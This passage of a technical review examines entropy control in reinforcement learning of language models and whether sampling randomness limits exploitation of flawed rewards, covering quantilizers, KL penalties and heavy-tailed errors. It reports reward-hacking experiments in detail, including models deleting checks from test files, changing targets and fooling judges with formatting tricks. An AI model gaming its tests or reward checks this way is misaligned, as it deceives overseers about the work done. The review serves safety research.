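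Li and colleagues based a method called Entrocraft on their theorem linking positive advantages to falling entropy. When entropy is below a chosen range, Entrocraft discards the responses with positive advantages and trains on the rest. When entropy is above the range, it discards those with negative advantages. Entropy reaches the range within a few steps, so a developer can schedule it in advance for the whole training run, much like a learning rate.

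Training with a constant entropy target of 0.5 nats became unstable after about 200,000 samples. By then the model was answering most problems correctly, and the steps that raise entropy depended on the few remaining failures. Steadily lowering the target range from 0.6–0.7 nats to 0.1–0.2 kept training stable past 400,000 samples. A linear decline did slightly better than a cosine one.

Qwen3-4B, trained on 100,000 Numina-Math problems, averaged 47.2% accuracy on three benchmarks with GRPO, 47.4% with clip-higher, 48.2% with Clip-Cov and 53.0% with Entrocraft (the paper gives 53.5%, which doesn't match the three scores). More than half of Entrocraft's lead over clip-higher came from AMC 2023, a 40-problem contest. In a longer run of 400,000 samples, Entrocraft led clip-higher by 1.1 points on MATH-500 and 2.6 on the 2025 AIME. Clip-Cov was ahead of Entrocraft on MATH-500 at 300,000 samples,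 then lost ground as its entropy exploded.

Chen, Shi and colleagues raise and lower entropy during training by changing their token-specific clipping limits, described earlier. In their main schedule, unlikely tokens in successful responses can gain more probability during the first half of training, which raises entropy. In the second half, unlikely tokens in failed responses can lose more probability, which lowers it. Switching halfway worked better than switching earlier or later. They also tested a schedule that lowers entropy first and one that lets it oscillate within a shrinking range. The best schedule differed between models.

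### How far the gains reach

The table gives each method's average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. The papers use different sets of benchmarks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Method | Base model | Training problems | GRPO | Clip-higher | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEnt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 45.0% | not tested | 46.8% |
| Clip-Cov | Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO | 45.8% | 47.2% | 50.3% |
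| KL-Cov | Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO | 45.8% | 47.2% | 52.2% |
| Top 20% of tokens | Qwen3-32B | DAPO | not tested | 66.6% | 70.7% |
| OPEFO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | 45.5% | 49.8% | 52.4% |
| SCOPE-RL | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | 51.6% | 51.9% | 54.8% |
| Entrocraft | Qwen3-4B | Numina-Math | 47.2% | 47.4% | 53.0% |
| Rise-then-fall clipping | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | 51.4% | 53.6% | 56.1% |

The clip-higher figures for SCOPE-RL and for the top 20% of tokens come from the full DAPO recipe.

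Every method in the table came first in its own developers' comparison, except Clip-Cov, which came second to KL-Cov. The baselines vary a lot between papers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with GRPO on the DAPO problems scored 26.7% on the 2024 AIME in the paper by Xu and colleagues, 32.1% in the one by Wang, Li and colleagues, and 24.4% in the one by Chen, Shi and colleagues. That range of nearly 8 points is larger than most of the gains in the table. Differences in settings probably explain much of it, and they make it hard to say which method is best.

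Nearly all the evidence comes from Qwen models trained on mathematics, and no test used a model with more than 32 billion parameters. A few tests used other models. Chen, Shi and colleagues trained Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, and their main schedule beat GRPO by about 4 points, though they did not test clip-higher there. Wang and colleagues tried Llama-3.1-8B, which at first solved only about 1% of the training problems. Reinforcement learning worked only after they fine-tuned it on 10,000 solutions written by a Qwen model, and they call the resulting improvement less convincing.

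Most of the tests on other subjects used models trained only on mathematics. Qwen3-32B also scored higher on LiveCodeBench with the top-20% method than with the full DAPO recipe. Chen, Shi and colleagues' main schedule raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on LiveCodeBench from 15.8% with GRPO to 24.8%, and on a general knowledge test from 60.2% to 65.7%. SCOPE-RL's gains over GRPO on three knowledge benchmarks were mostly between 0 and 3 points. These results suggest that the benefits carry over to other subjects, but they don't show how the methods behave when models are trained on other tasks. Verma's search agent is one of the few examples of that kind of training.

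### What the extra entropy is for

The developers of these methods mostly want entropy because it helps training find higher-scoring responses. Shen's AEnt lowers the entropy bonus when entropy is high so that the policy concentrates on reward again, which reduces entropy. Chen, Shi and colleagues recommend high entropy early for exploration and lower entropy later for performance and stable output. Entrocraft's schedule ends at 0.1 to 0.2 nats, well above the 0.02 or so of a collapsed GRPO model but far below the schedule's starting range.

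Letting entropy fall at the end of training seems to improve accuracy. Entrocraft scored 79.0% on MATH-500 in the run that finished at 100,000 samples, but 76.9% at the same point in the 400,000-sample run, when its entropy target was presumably still high. GRPO scored about 75% in both. The final decline may have helped the model apply what it had learned more reliably.

Methods that kept more entropy did not consistently score higher in Yu and colleagues' comparison of six algorithms, which suggests that entropy should not be a goal in itself. One of the six, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it answered 71.0% of MATH-500 correctly with greedy decoding. The best model on that measure, trained with DAPO, reached 77.2%.

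Xu and colleagues come closest to valuing variety for its own sake, since they want the trained policy to keep enough entropy to preserve diversity. But they too chose checkpoints by average accuracy, and they measured exploration by pass@k, which improves with variety only if the k responses are more likely to include a correct one.

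## Why would randomness keep a model moderate?

Apart from its use in training, randomness appeals to writers on AI safety because it might limit the damage from a flawed reward. An agent that always takes the top-scoring option will take a harmful one whenever the score is wrong at the top, while an agent that picks at random among good options will usually miss it. Applied to language models, this gives an argument in four steps:

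1. A proxy reward, the measurable score that training uses in place of what the designers want, is reliable for ordinary outputs and unreliable for extreme ones.
2. A policy that spreads its probability over many good outputs seldom produces the extreme one.
3. Trained language models sample from such a spread-out distribution.
4. Trained language models therefore pursue the proxy reward only moderately.

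No single author seems to have made the whole argument. It combines the observation that language models choose tokens at random with published ideas about soft optimisation, which means favouring high-scoring options without always taking the highest-scoring one. Measurements of policy entropy are relevant to the third step. The conclusion is doubtful even for a model that stays random, because the published guarantees depend on the policy being close to a trusted distribution, and a random policy can be far from one.

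### Why proxies fail at the extremes

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. *Another view of quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a proxy is off by only 0.01 on average over the actions that some base distribution produces. The proxy could still overrate an action with a base probability of 1 in 100,000 by as much as 1,000 points, because such a rare action barely affects the average. An agent that searches for the highest score will find these overrated actions if they exist.

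The effect appears even without training, when responses are selected at inference time. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N responses and a scorer picks the top one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes this method's weakness to learned reward models that match the true reward only on typical samples from the model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-N, the true reward inevitably rises at first and then declines as selection gets stronger.

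Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, measured this in simulated robots, using a scorer with deliberately added errors. In one task, placing a frying pan, they added noise of about 10 cm to the scorer's predicted object positions. Raising N from 5 to 75 increased the predicted reward of the chosen actions from 0.119 to 0.196, while their true reward fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never finished the task, although it always did with an accurate scorer.

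Across all 60 tasks, going from one candidate to 75 with the flawed scorers still raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, about half the gain from a perfect scorer. So a faulty proxy can keep improving the average result while it ruins the results on particular tasks.

### The quantilizer and its bound

Taylor proposed the quantilizer to deal with faulty proxies. It starts from a base distribution of actions that the designers trust, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks those actions by expected score and samples at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

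Because the top fraction has a total base probability of q, sampling only from it multiplies each action's probability by at most 1/q:

quantilizer's probability of an action ≤ base probability / q

With q = 0.01, an outcome with a base probability of 1 in 100,000 has a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. According to *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, the expected harm from a 0.01-quantilizer is also at most 100 times that from the base distribution. This holds for any non-negative harm, including one that nobody has thought to measure.

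Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee scores higher. If a strategy gave any action more than 1/q times its base probability, harm from that action alone could break the guarantee. The best strategy within this limit is a quantilizer, which gives the top-scoring action as much probability as the limit allows, then does the same for the next action, until the probabilities add up to 1.

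Quantilization also limits how much the proxy's error can grow. If the proxy is off by 0.01 on average under the base distribution, it is off by at most 0.1 on average for a 0.1-quantilizer and by at most 1 for a 0.01-quantilizer. Designers who know how accurate their proxy is on ordinary actions can therefore choose how hard the agent should optimise, which is the main appeal of soft optimisation. The hope is that an agent that optimises less hard can use a rougher goal than a full maximiser, which needs a nearly perfect one. Jeremy Gillen's 2023 essay *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, listed in LessWrong's *Quantilization* index, is named for this benefit.

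Best-of-N sampling has the same guarantee with q = 1/N, because it can return only an output that was among the N draws. With 100 draws, the chance of returning a 1-in-100,000 output is again at most 1 in 1,000. Commenters in *Explained simply quantilizers*, a LessWrong discussion, suggest building quantilizers from language models in roughly this way.

The bound has several limits:

- **Scale.** A harm that the base distribution would cause ten times in a million responses could happen up to 1,000 times at q = 0.01.
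- **Repetition.** Two separate choices at q = 1/8 can make a harmful pair of actions 64 times as likely, whereas quantilizing the pair as a whole limits the increase to a factor of eight. A rule that sampled from the top half of the distribution at each token would allow a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ over a response of 1,000 tokens. Mild selection at every step therefore gives no useful bound on the whole response.
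- **The base distribution.** MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility, and that everything depends on how the designers specify the base distribution.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits what the designer wants into the stated reward and an unstated remainder. Under this split, quantilization gives the best worst-case guarantee if there is a limit to how far the stated reward can fall below an action's true value to the designer. Without such a limit, pure imitation or pure optimisation gives a better guarantee.

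Carey also tested quantilizers trained on human demonstrations in three simple control tasks and games with deliberately flawed rewards. In all three, they beat a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the flawed reward. They did clearly better than plain imitation in one task, a hopping robot at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. These included the pinball game, the only task with any theoretical guarantee.

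### Reading a trained model as a soft optimiser

The KL penalty makes RLHF resemble quantilization. As derived earlier, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp(R/β)/Z. A quantilizer multiplies the reference probability by 1/q for actions above the cut-off and by zero for those below.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the normalising constant Z is at least 1, so no response can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely. That limit is about 148 at β = 0.2, close to the limit for a 0.01-quantilizer. It is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05, the value that the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* reports for the open-instruct training library. These figures depend on the scale of the reward, but they show how quickly the limit stops being meaningful as the penalty weakens.

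With pass-or-fail rewards, the target becomes exactly a quantilizer as β approaches zero. It is the reference model with its failing answers removed, and q is the reference model's pass rate. On a problem that the reference model passes 10% of the time, an answer that exploits a flaw in the checker becomes at most ten times as likely. If the reference model passes only 4 times in 10,000 and three of those passes are exploits, the target produces an exploit 75% of the time. The bound is weakest on hard problems, where exploits are also likely to make up more of the passes.

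Several authors have applied parts of this reasoning to language models. In *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), Carey suggests that models such as GPT-3 can be seen as quantilizers because they generate human-like text. Carey considers the resulting guarantees very weak, since the effective q, the likelihood that a person would have written the prompt, is tiny. A commenter in *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, an online discussion of the argument by Korbak and colleagues, doubts that people will ever give good feedback on complex tasks and calls staying close to existing data an important protection against optimising bad feedback. These authors rely on closeness to human text or to a reference model, and none of them claims that random sampling alone keeps a model moderate.

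### Randomness is not closeness

A policy can be very random without being moderate. Suppose a grading program has a bug, and a policy picks evenly among a million different texts that trigger it. Its entropy is 13.8 nats per response, yet it exploits the bug every time. The second step of the argument assumes that the extreme outputs are few and that the policy gives most of its probability to other outputs, but high entropy alone doesn't guarantee either.

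A policy can also be close to a trusted distribution without being random. If the reference model gives one answer half the time, a policy that always gives that answer has zero entropy but has only doubled the answer's probability, which a 0.5-quantilizer allows.

Staying close to the trusted distribution implies randomness when that distribution is spread thinly over many responses. If the reference model gives no single response a probability above e⁻¹⁰⁰, a 0.01-quantilizer can't give any response more than 100 times that, so its entropy is at least 95 nats. For long responses, high entropy is therefore partly a result of closeness. But high entropy doesn't imply closeness, as the million exploits show.

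Carey's paper includes a theorem on how a quantilizer's protection depends on closeness to the demonstrators' behavior. If a strategy gives any probability to an action the demonstrators never take, its worst-case loss has no limit. Adding randomness over unfamiliar actions therefore removes the protection.

An entropy bonus adds randomness of this kind. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) shows that the best policy under a bonus of strength α gives each response a probability proportional to exp(R/α). The KL penalty gives the same formula if the reference model is replaced by a uniform distribution over all texts. Almost all of those texts are gibberish, so this distribution is a poor reference.

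They also compared the bonus with the KL penalty during training. They used a learned reward model to train Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o-mini judged the results against reference summaries. Before this training, the 1-billion-parameter model won 30–35% of its comparisons. Well-behaved runs with a KL penalty reached 50–55%.

With the entropy bonus and the same learning rate, the smaller model learned to exploit the reward model at every bonus strength tested. A learning rate ten times lower gave win rates around 50%, but so did a run with no bonus. The larger model never beat its starting point with the bonus, even at one-twentieth of the learning rate that worked with the KL penalty.

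Çağatan and Akgün observed that entropy rose in the runs that went wrong and fell in the strong ones, and they infer that entropy makes exploitation worse. The cause could also run the other way, since a model that drifts into odd text may become less certain. The evidence that the entropy bonus failed to protect the models is firmer. The KL penalty wasn't always safe either, because a run that differed only in its coefficient also exploited the reward model.

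Khattar and colleagues tested a gentler use of randomness, in which a robot drew one of 75 candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores, instead of always executing the top-scoring one. When the scorer's simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, the best setting raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations of the safety rules from 7.8% to 5.2%. The gains were similar when the simulated arm responded too strongly. With noisy object positions, the best safe-completion rate was 45.8%, compared with 44.5% for the top-scoring candidate.

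These gains are modest, and each was measured over 600 episodes per setting, so a 4-point difference is about one and a half standard errors if the episodes are independent. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of randomness from the effect of staying close to the robot's original policy, because all the candidates came from that policy and choosing among them more randomly moves behaviour back towards it.

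### Heavy-tailed errors

Keeping a model close to the original, as measured by the KL penalty, can also fail. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of true value and an error. The outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. An error is light-tailed if its probability shrinks at least exponentially with its size, and heavy-tailed if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

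With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can get a very high proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference model stays close to zero. It can behave like the reference model nearly all the time and, with probability 10/t, give a response whose error is above some large value t. This adds at least about 10 points to the average reward, however large t is. The table shows the KL divergence when the reference model's chance of an error above t is 1/t³ and when it is e⁻ᵗ.

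| Error size t | How often the policy cheats | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the heavy-tailed case, the penalty approaches zero as the cheating becomes rarer and more extreme, so it hardly discourages the cheating. Such a policy is also nearly as random as the reference model, so its entropy would not reveal the cheating. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, in which the proxy reward is enormous but the true value is no higher than the reference model's.

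A 0.01-quantilizer blocks this policy because it limits each response separately, to at most 100 times its original probability. In the last row, an extreme response becomes 10 trillion times more likely. The KL penalty can stay small despite that increase because it is an average over the policy's responses, and the extreme response is still rare.

But choosing at random among high-scoring outputs can still lose the benefits of optimisation. Kwa and colleagues also analyse an agent that samples from all outputs above a score threshold. If the errors in the score are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average true value falls back to that of the reference model as the threshold rises, because nearly all the highest scores are due to error.

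If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, loosening the KL penalty raises true value without limit, provided that true value has no upper bound. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the intermediate cases, in which further optimisation goes from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the goal's.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with a reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and with Starling 7B-alpha, and also gave Starling 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with high scores. The best had a reward about 1.9 points above the average, but Llama was so unlikely to write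 it that using it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence from Llama by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only 0.02.

This is reassuring about the two reward models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. Pass-or-fail rewards are safer still in this respect, because a bounded score can't have a heavy tail. But bounding a reward can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to care about huge losses.

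Light-tailed errors also don't guarantee a good outcome if the errors depend on true value, and Kwa and colleagues think they do depend on it in practice. They cite experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which true quality fell as optimisation against small reward models increased. They explain the drop by saying that responses with large errors tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't account for the success of RLHF.

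### When the trusted model is only an imitation

The reference model is a learned imitation of human writing, so a policy can stay close to it without staying close to people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Suppose trusted people never take some action, but a model trained to imitate them gives it a small probability because the training data don't rule it out. A policy identical to the imitator then has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the people.

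Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every program that could be producing the actions it observes and gives shorter programs more weight. One of these programs copies a careful person until an event that has never happened before, then does whatever earns the most reward. Until the event, it predicts the same actions as a program that stays careful, so no amount of earlier data can lower its weight relative to the careful program. If its description is 20 bits longer, it keeps about a millionth of the careful program's weight. A policy that waits for the event and then switches to seeking reward therefore accumulates a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, however long it runs.

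More training data helps very little. The events that still haven't happened are more complicated, which raises the penalty for the switch, but this penalty rises more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a real model, Mixtral-8x7B. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and an automatic sentiment scorer rewarded it for positive replies from the student. The original Mixtral served as both the student and the reference model. The policy had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation, instead of a penalty.

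With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and once both sides are silent, further silence is easy to predict and uses almost none of the 20 nats. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat policy's 88.7% of the time, and to the 10-nat policy's 84.7% of the time.

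A KL budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the reference model would show once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that 22,000 real conversations would include even one in which a teacher keeps answering a student with silence. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a small KL divergence per token offers little reassurance.

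A silent teacher is a nuisance rather than a catastrophe, and the theorem describes an idealised imitator that nobody can build. The experiment also didn't test whether policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are generally simple, which must be true for the theorem to apply to real systems. It did show a policy using a modest budget to settle on simple behaviour that people would rarely show.

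The proposed remedy is to replace the trusted distribution with a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the people gives it. With high probability, this value never exceeds the people's own probability for the action, so a policy that stays within a KL budget of the imitator also stays within that budget of the people. The imitator's probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently for a large model.

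## What do nearly deterministic models imply for that argument?

Many RLVR models don't sample from a spread-out distribution, at least token by token and on the kind of problem they trained on. The argument for moderation therefore fails for these models, but that doesn't show that they maximise their proxy reward. Policy entropy is a poor guide to whether a model exploits a flawed reward. In the experiments that come closest to testing the link, exploitation depended more on how often the starting model already produced the exploit and how firmly training held the policy near that model.

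### Where the premise fails

Ordinary GRPO lowered the policy entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 0.37 to 0.018 nats in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. If the remaining entropy were spread evenly across positions, with two possible tokens at each, top-p sampling at 0.95 would always discard the less likely token, and the model would write the same text every time. Real models concentrate their uncertainty at a minority of positions, so top-p sampling would still leave some choices.

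The choices that still vary support the argument only if they determine whether the model exploits the reward. If a coding model always edits the test file instead of solving the problem, varying its variable names does not make it more moderate.

The premise holds up better under other training recipes. Clip-higher left the same model's entropy at 0.54 nats, above its starting value. Developers' training choices therefore determine, often unintentionally, whether a model stays random, and nobody can infer the result just from knowing that language models sample their tokens.

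### Randomness without an anchor

Developers who prevent collapse usually do it to help training find better answers. Mistral's researchers first tried an entropy bonus on a model with 3 billion parameters, according to *Magistral* (2025), the company's report on its reasoning model. Entropy fell despite the bonus when they trained on mathematics alone, but the same coefficient made entropy explode when they trained on mathematics and code together. They raised the upper clipping limit instead, which kept entropy up on mathematics and let it decline on the mixed data. They also tried a KL penalty that used a moving average of the policy's own weights as its reference, but found it simpler to adjust the clipping limit by hand.

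The quantilizer's guarantee requires the policy to be tied to a trusted distribution, and neither technique provides that tie. A moving average of the policy's weights follows the policy, only more slowly. The limits used in clipping are relative to the policy that generated the latest batch, so they also move as the policy changes.

An entropy bonus can pull the policy away from sensible text. In *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026), a bonus with a coefficient of 0.05 pushed a policy to the uniform distribution. The damage grows with response length. If a bonus gives senseless tokens a total probability of 0.1% at each step, about 10% of 100-token responses contain at least one, but practically every 10,000-token response does.

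### Collapse is not maximisation

A model can become nearly deterministic without learning to choose the highest-scoring option. Entropy also falls when rewards are random and there is nothing to maximise, and Olmo 3's Think models lost most of their output diversity while imitating examples, before their training used any reward.

A model can also settle on a poor option when the reward is real. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based games, so that a language model could play them as text. In one game, the agent must reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, and those with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. Each step costs a point, and both the water and the goal end the game, so walking straight into the water scored better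 than wandering for a long time. GRPO compared only four attempts at a time and reinforced the least bad one. One run with a 14-billion-parameter model found the goal and scored about 45, close to the maximum, so a far better policy was available.

A true maximiser would switch to a better-scoring exploit if one existed, but a collapsed policy would probably never sample it. Collapse could therefore protect against exploits the model hasn't yet found, and methods that restore exploration could help it find them. Collapse doesn't protect against an exploit that the policy found early and settled on.

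### Entropy and exploitation vary separately

Suppose a grading program has a flaw. A model that chooses evenly among eight texts that all trigger the flaw has a response entropy of ln 8, or 2.08 nats, and exploits the grader every time, while a model that always gives the same honest answer has zero entropy and never exploits it.

| | Exploits the proxy | Does not exploit the proxy |
|---|---|---|
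| High entropy | Eight equally likely texts that trigger the flaw (2.08 nats) | Eight equally likely honest solutions (2.08 nats) |
| Low entropy | One text that triggers the flaw, every time (0 nats) | One honest answer, every time (0 nats) |

Entropy distinguishes the rows of this table, and safety depends on the columns. The relation can be stated exactly. Let e be the share of a model's responses to a prompt that exploit the flaw. The entropy of the whole response is then

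H = h(e) + e × H(exploits) + (1 − e) × H(other responses)

where h(e) = −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether a response will exploit the flaw. This is the split that Yu and colleagues used for correct and incorrect responses, applied to a different question. The first term can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If a long response has 250 nats of entropy, at most 0.69 of them concern exploitation, and the rest describe variety within the two groups. A developer who measured the total perfectly would learn almost nothing about e.

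If the total entropy is below 0.1 nats, then h(e) is too, so e is either below about 2% or above about 98%. A model this close to deterministic exploits a flaw in either nearly all or nearly none of its responses to a given prompt, and the developer can't tell which from the entropy alone. Few models reach 0.1 nats for a whole long response, but the closer they get, the less room there is for the intermediate exploitation rates that the moderation argument predicts.

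### Experiments that changed entropy

Çağatan and Zhao also tested an entropy bonus. In one of their games, a boat race, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The designers want it to complete laps, and a hidden score not used in training measures whether it does. But the agent can also earn points by stepping back and forth over a single tile. After training, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did this, earning about 22 points of visible reward and a hidden score near zero.

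The visible reward barely favoured laps over the loop. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that completed laps without any training on the game, earned 24 points of visible reward and a hidden score of 48. The loop was therefore an ordinary behaviour that a softer optimiser would not usually have missed. The models found it at once, and GRPO reinforced it before they had sampled a lap.

With an entropy coefficient of 0.01, the models settled on the same exploits as before. With 0.1, training broke down and the models wrote incoherent text. All these runs also used a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.01), which didn't prevent the exploits either. Çağatan and Zhao tried only two entropy coefficients, so a value in between might have worked, and they tested only small models in simple games.

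Nearly deterministic models suggest that token-level randomness is the wrong kind for this problem, because finding a lap requires sticking with a different plan for many moves. Suppose a lap takes eight moves, and at each one the model chooses the lap over the loop with a probability of 20%. It then completes a lap about once in 390,000 attempts. If the model instead chose once, at the start, with the same probability and kept to its choice, it would complete a lap in one attempt out of five. An entropy bonus mostly adds randomness to individual tokens.

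The other test comes from Çağatan and Akgün, who found that an entropy bonus did not stop Pythia models trained on summarisation from exploiting a learned reward model. They also tried penalising entropy instead. At a learning rate where the 1-billion-parameter model had exploited the reward model under every bonus, it trained stably with penalty coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1. With 0.05, it did about as well as under a KL penalty. If randomness kept models moderate, penalising it should have made exploitation worse.

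The reversal didn't work for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Small coefficients stalled its learning, and coefficients of 0.1 or more led it to exploit the reward model, as the bonus had. Each configuration ran only once, and the results showed no consistent trend with model size. The 6.9-billion-parameter model behaved like the smallest one, training stably at a low learning rate and exploiting the reward model at a higher one.

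Çağatan and Akgün trace the difference between the KL penalty and the entropy bonus to their formulas. For a response with probability p under the policy and p₀ under the reference model, the KL penalty is proportional to ln p − ln p₀, while the entropy bonus is proportional to −ln p. Suppose the policy gives a response a probability of e⁻⁵⁰. The KL penalty is zero if the reference model gives it the same probability, and 40β if the reference model gives it e⁻⁹⁰. The entropy bonus is the same in both cases, so it does not pull the policy back when it drifts into text that the reference model would hardly ever write. Tighter clipping did not stop the drift in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, even with a clipping range of 0.0001 instead of 0.2.

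### Experiments that changed the temperature

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which exploitation is easy to measure. The model receives several numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It can edit both the solution file and the test file. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the expression is correct. A response that passes the test with a wrong answer counts as a hack.

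They trained eight models with GRPO directly, and only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini before applying GRPO. About 1.2% of those solutions were hacks, which o4-mini had produced unprompted. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked, but several learned to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

Khalifa and colleagues measured the hacking rate of two trained models with greedy decoding (temperature 0) and with ordinary sampling (temperature 1).

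| Model and training | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuning then GRPO | 96.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GRPO only | 60.7% | 60.0% |

Random sampling lowered the hacking rate by 11 points in one model and by less than a point in the other. The 11 points may overstate the benefit, because a response that fails the test counts as not hacking, and sampling at temperature 1 probably makes more responses fail. Each model also used nearly the same hack every time. Nearly all the larger model's hacks removed the check from the test file, while all the smaller model's hacks changed the target to a number the model could reach. Khalifa and colleagues describe the larger model's behaviour as mode collapse around the hack.

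The share of hacks in the fine-tuning data mattered far more than the temperature. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the data and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero and true accuracy reached about 78%. In a separate experiment with 2,000 fine-tuning examples, they varied the share of hacks from 5% to 20%. Hacking generally started earlier when the share was larger, and in two of the three models the hacking rate also levelled off lowest with the 5% share.

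Randomness has worked better in selection at inference time. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* tests soft best-of-n, which resembles the gentler selection that Khattar and colleagues tried on robots. A temperature sets how strongly the method favours higher scores. In a synthetic test where the proxy was wrong only at the very top of its range, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature avoided the decline in true reward that ordinary best-of-n suffered at large n.

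Ordinary best-of-n also reached a peak when stopped at the right value of n, so part of the gain comes from optimising less. Finding the best temperature presumably requires some estimate of the true reward, which a developer with a flawed proxy lacks.

Stronger selection doesn't always lead to more exploits. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a selector model chose among several candidate actions at each turn of a task. A judge then looked for forbidden shortcuts, such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution, and flagged 17 of 2,300 passing attempts. The rate was 0.7% with selection and 0.9% without it. Selection can only pick an exploit that is among the candidates, and here the underlying model seldom proposed one. In at least one task, though, the selector chose the shortcut, and with so few flagged attempts, the results can't rule out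 a modest increase.

### Experiments that changed the KL penalty

The clearest comparison with and without a KL penalty comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, using as the reward either an automatic check of the final answer or a score from 1 to 5 given by a small language model. This model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, could see the correct answer but was easy to fool.

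They also tested gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients of the reward with respect to the model's weights. This steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely change the reward. The idea is that exploits tend to be sharp peaks in the reward. The table shows true accuracy on test problems.

| Training | 0.5B, automatic check | 0.5B, fallible judge | 1.5B, automatic check | 1.5B, fallible judge |
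|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the larger model's accuracy under the fallible judge fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Models trained this way fooled the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage in the larger model but little of it in the smaller one. It also lowered the smaller model's accuracy under the reliable check by 8 points. The results for the larger model come from single runs, and those for the smaller one are averages of three.

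Gradient regularisation did best in every column, although it does not keep the policy random or close to the reference model. This result is the strongest sign in these experiments that a developer can reduce exploitation without relying on either property. Ackermann and colleagues caution that the method could favour a region where the reward is flat but wrong.

Whether a KL penalty helps depends on the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares an ordinary reward model with one fine-tuned to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. The KL penalty made the policy much better with the ordinary model but worse with the pessimistic one. In *ODIN* (2024), an earlier study of RLHF models that gained reward by writing longer answers, the KL penalty mattered little once the reward was capped.

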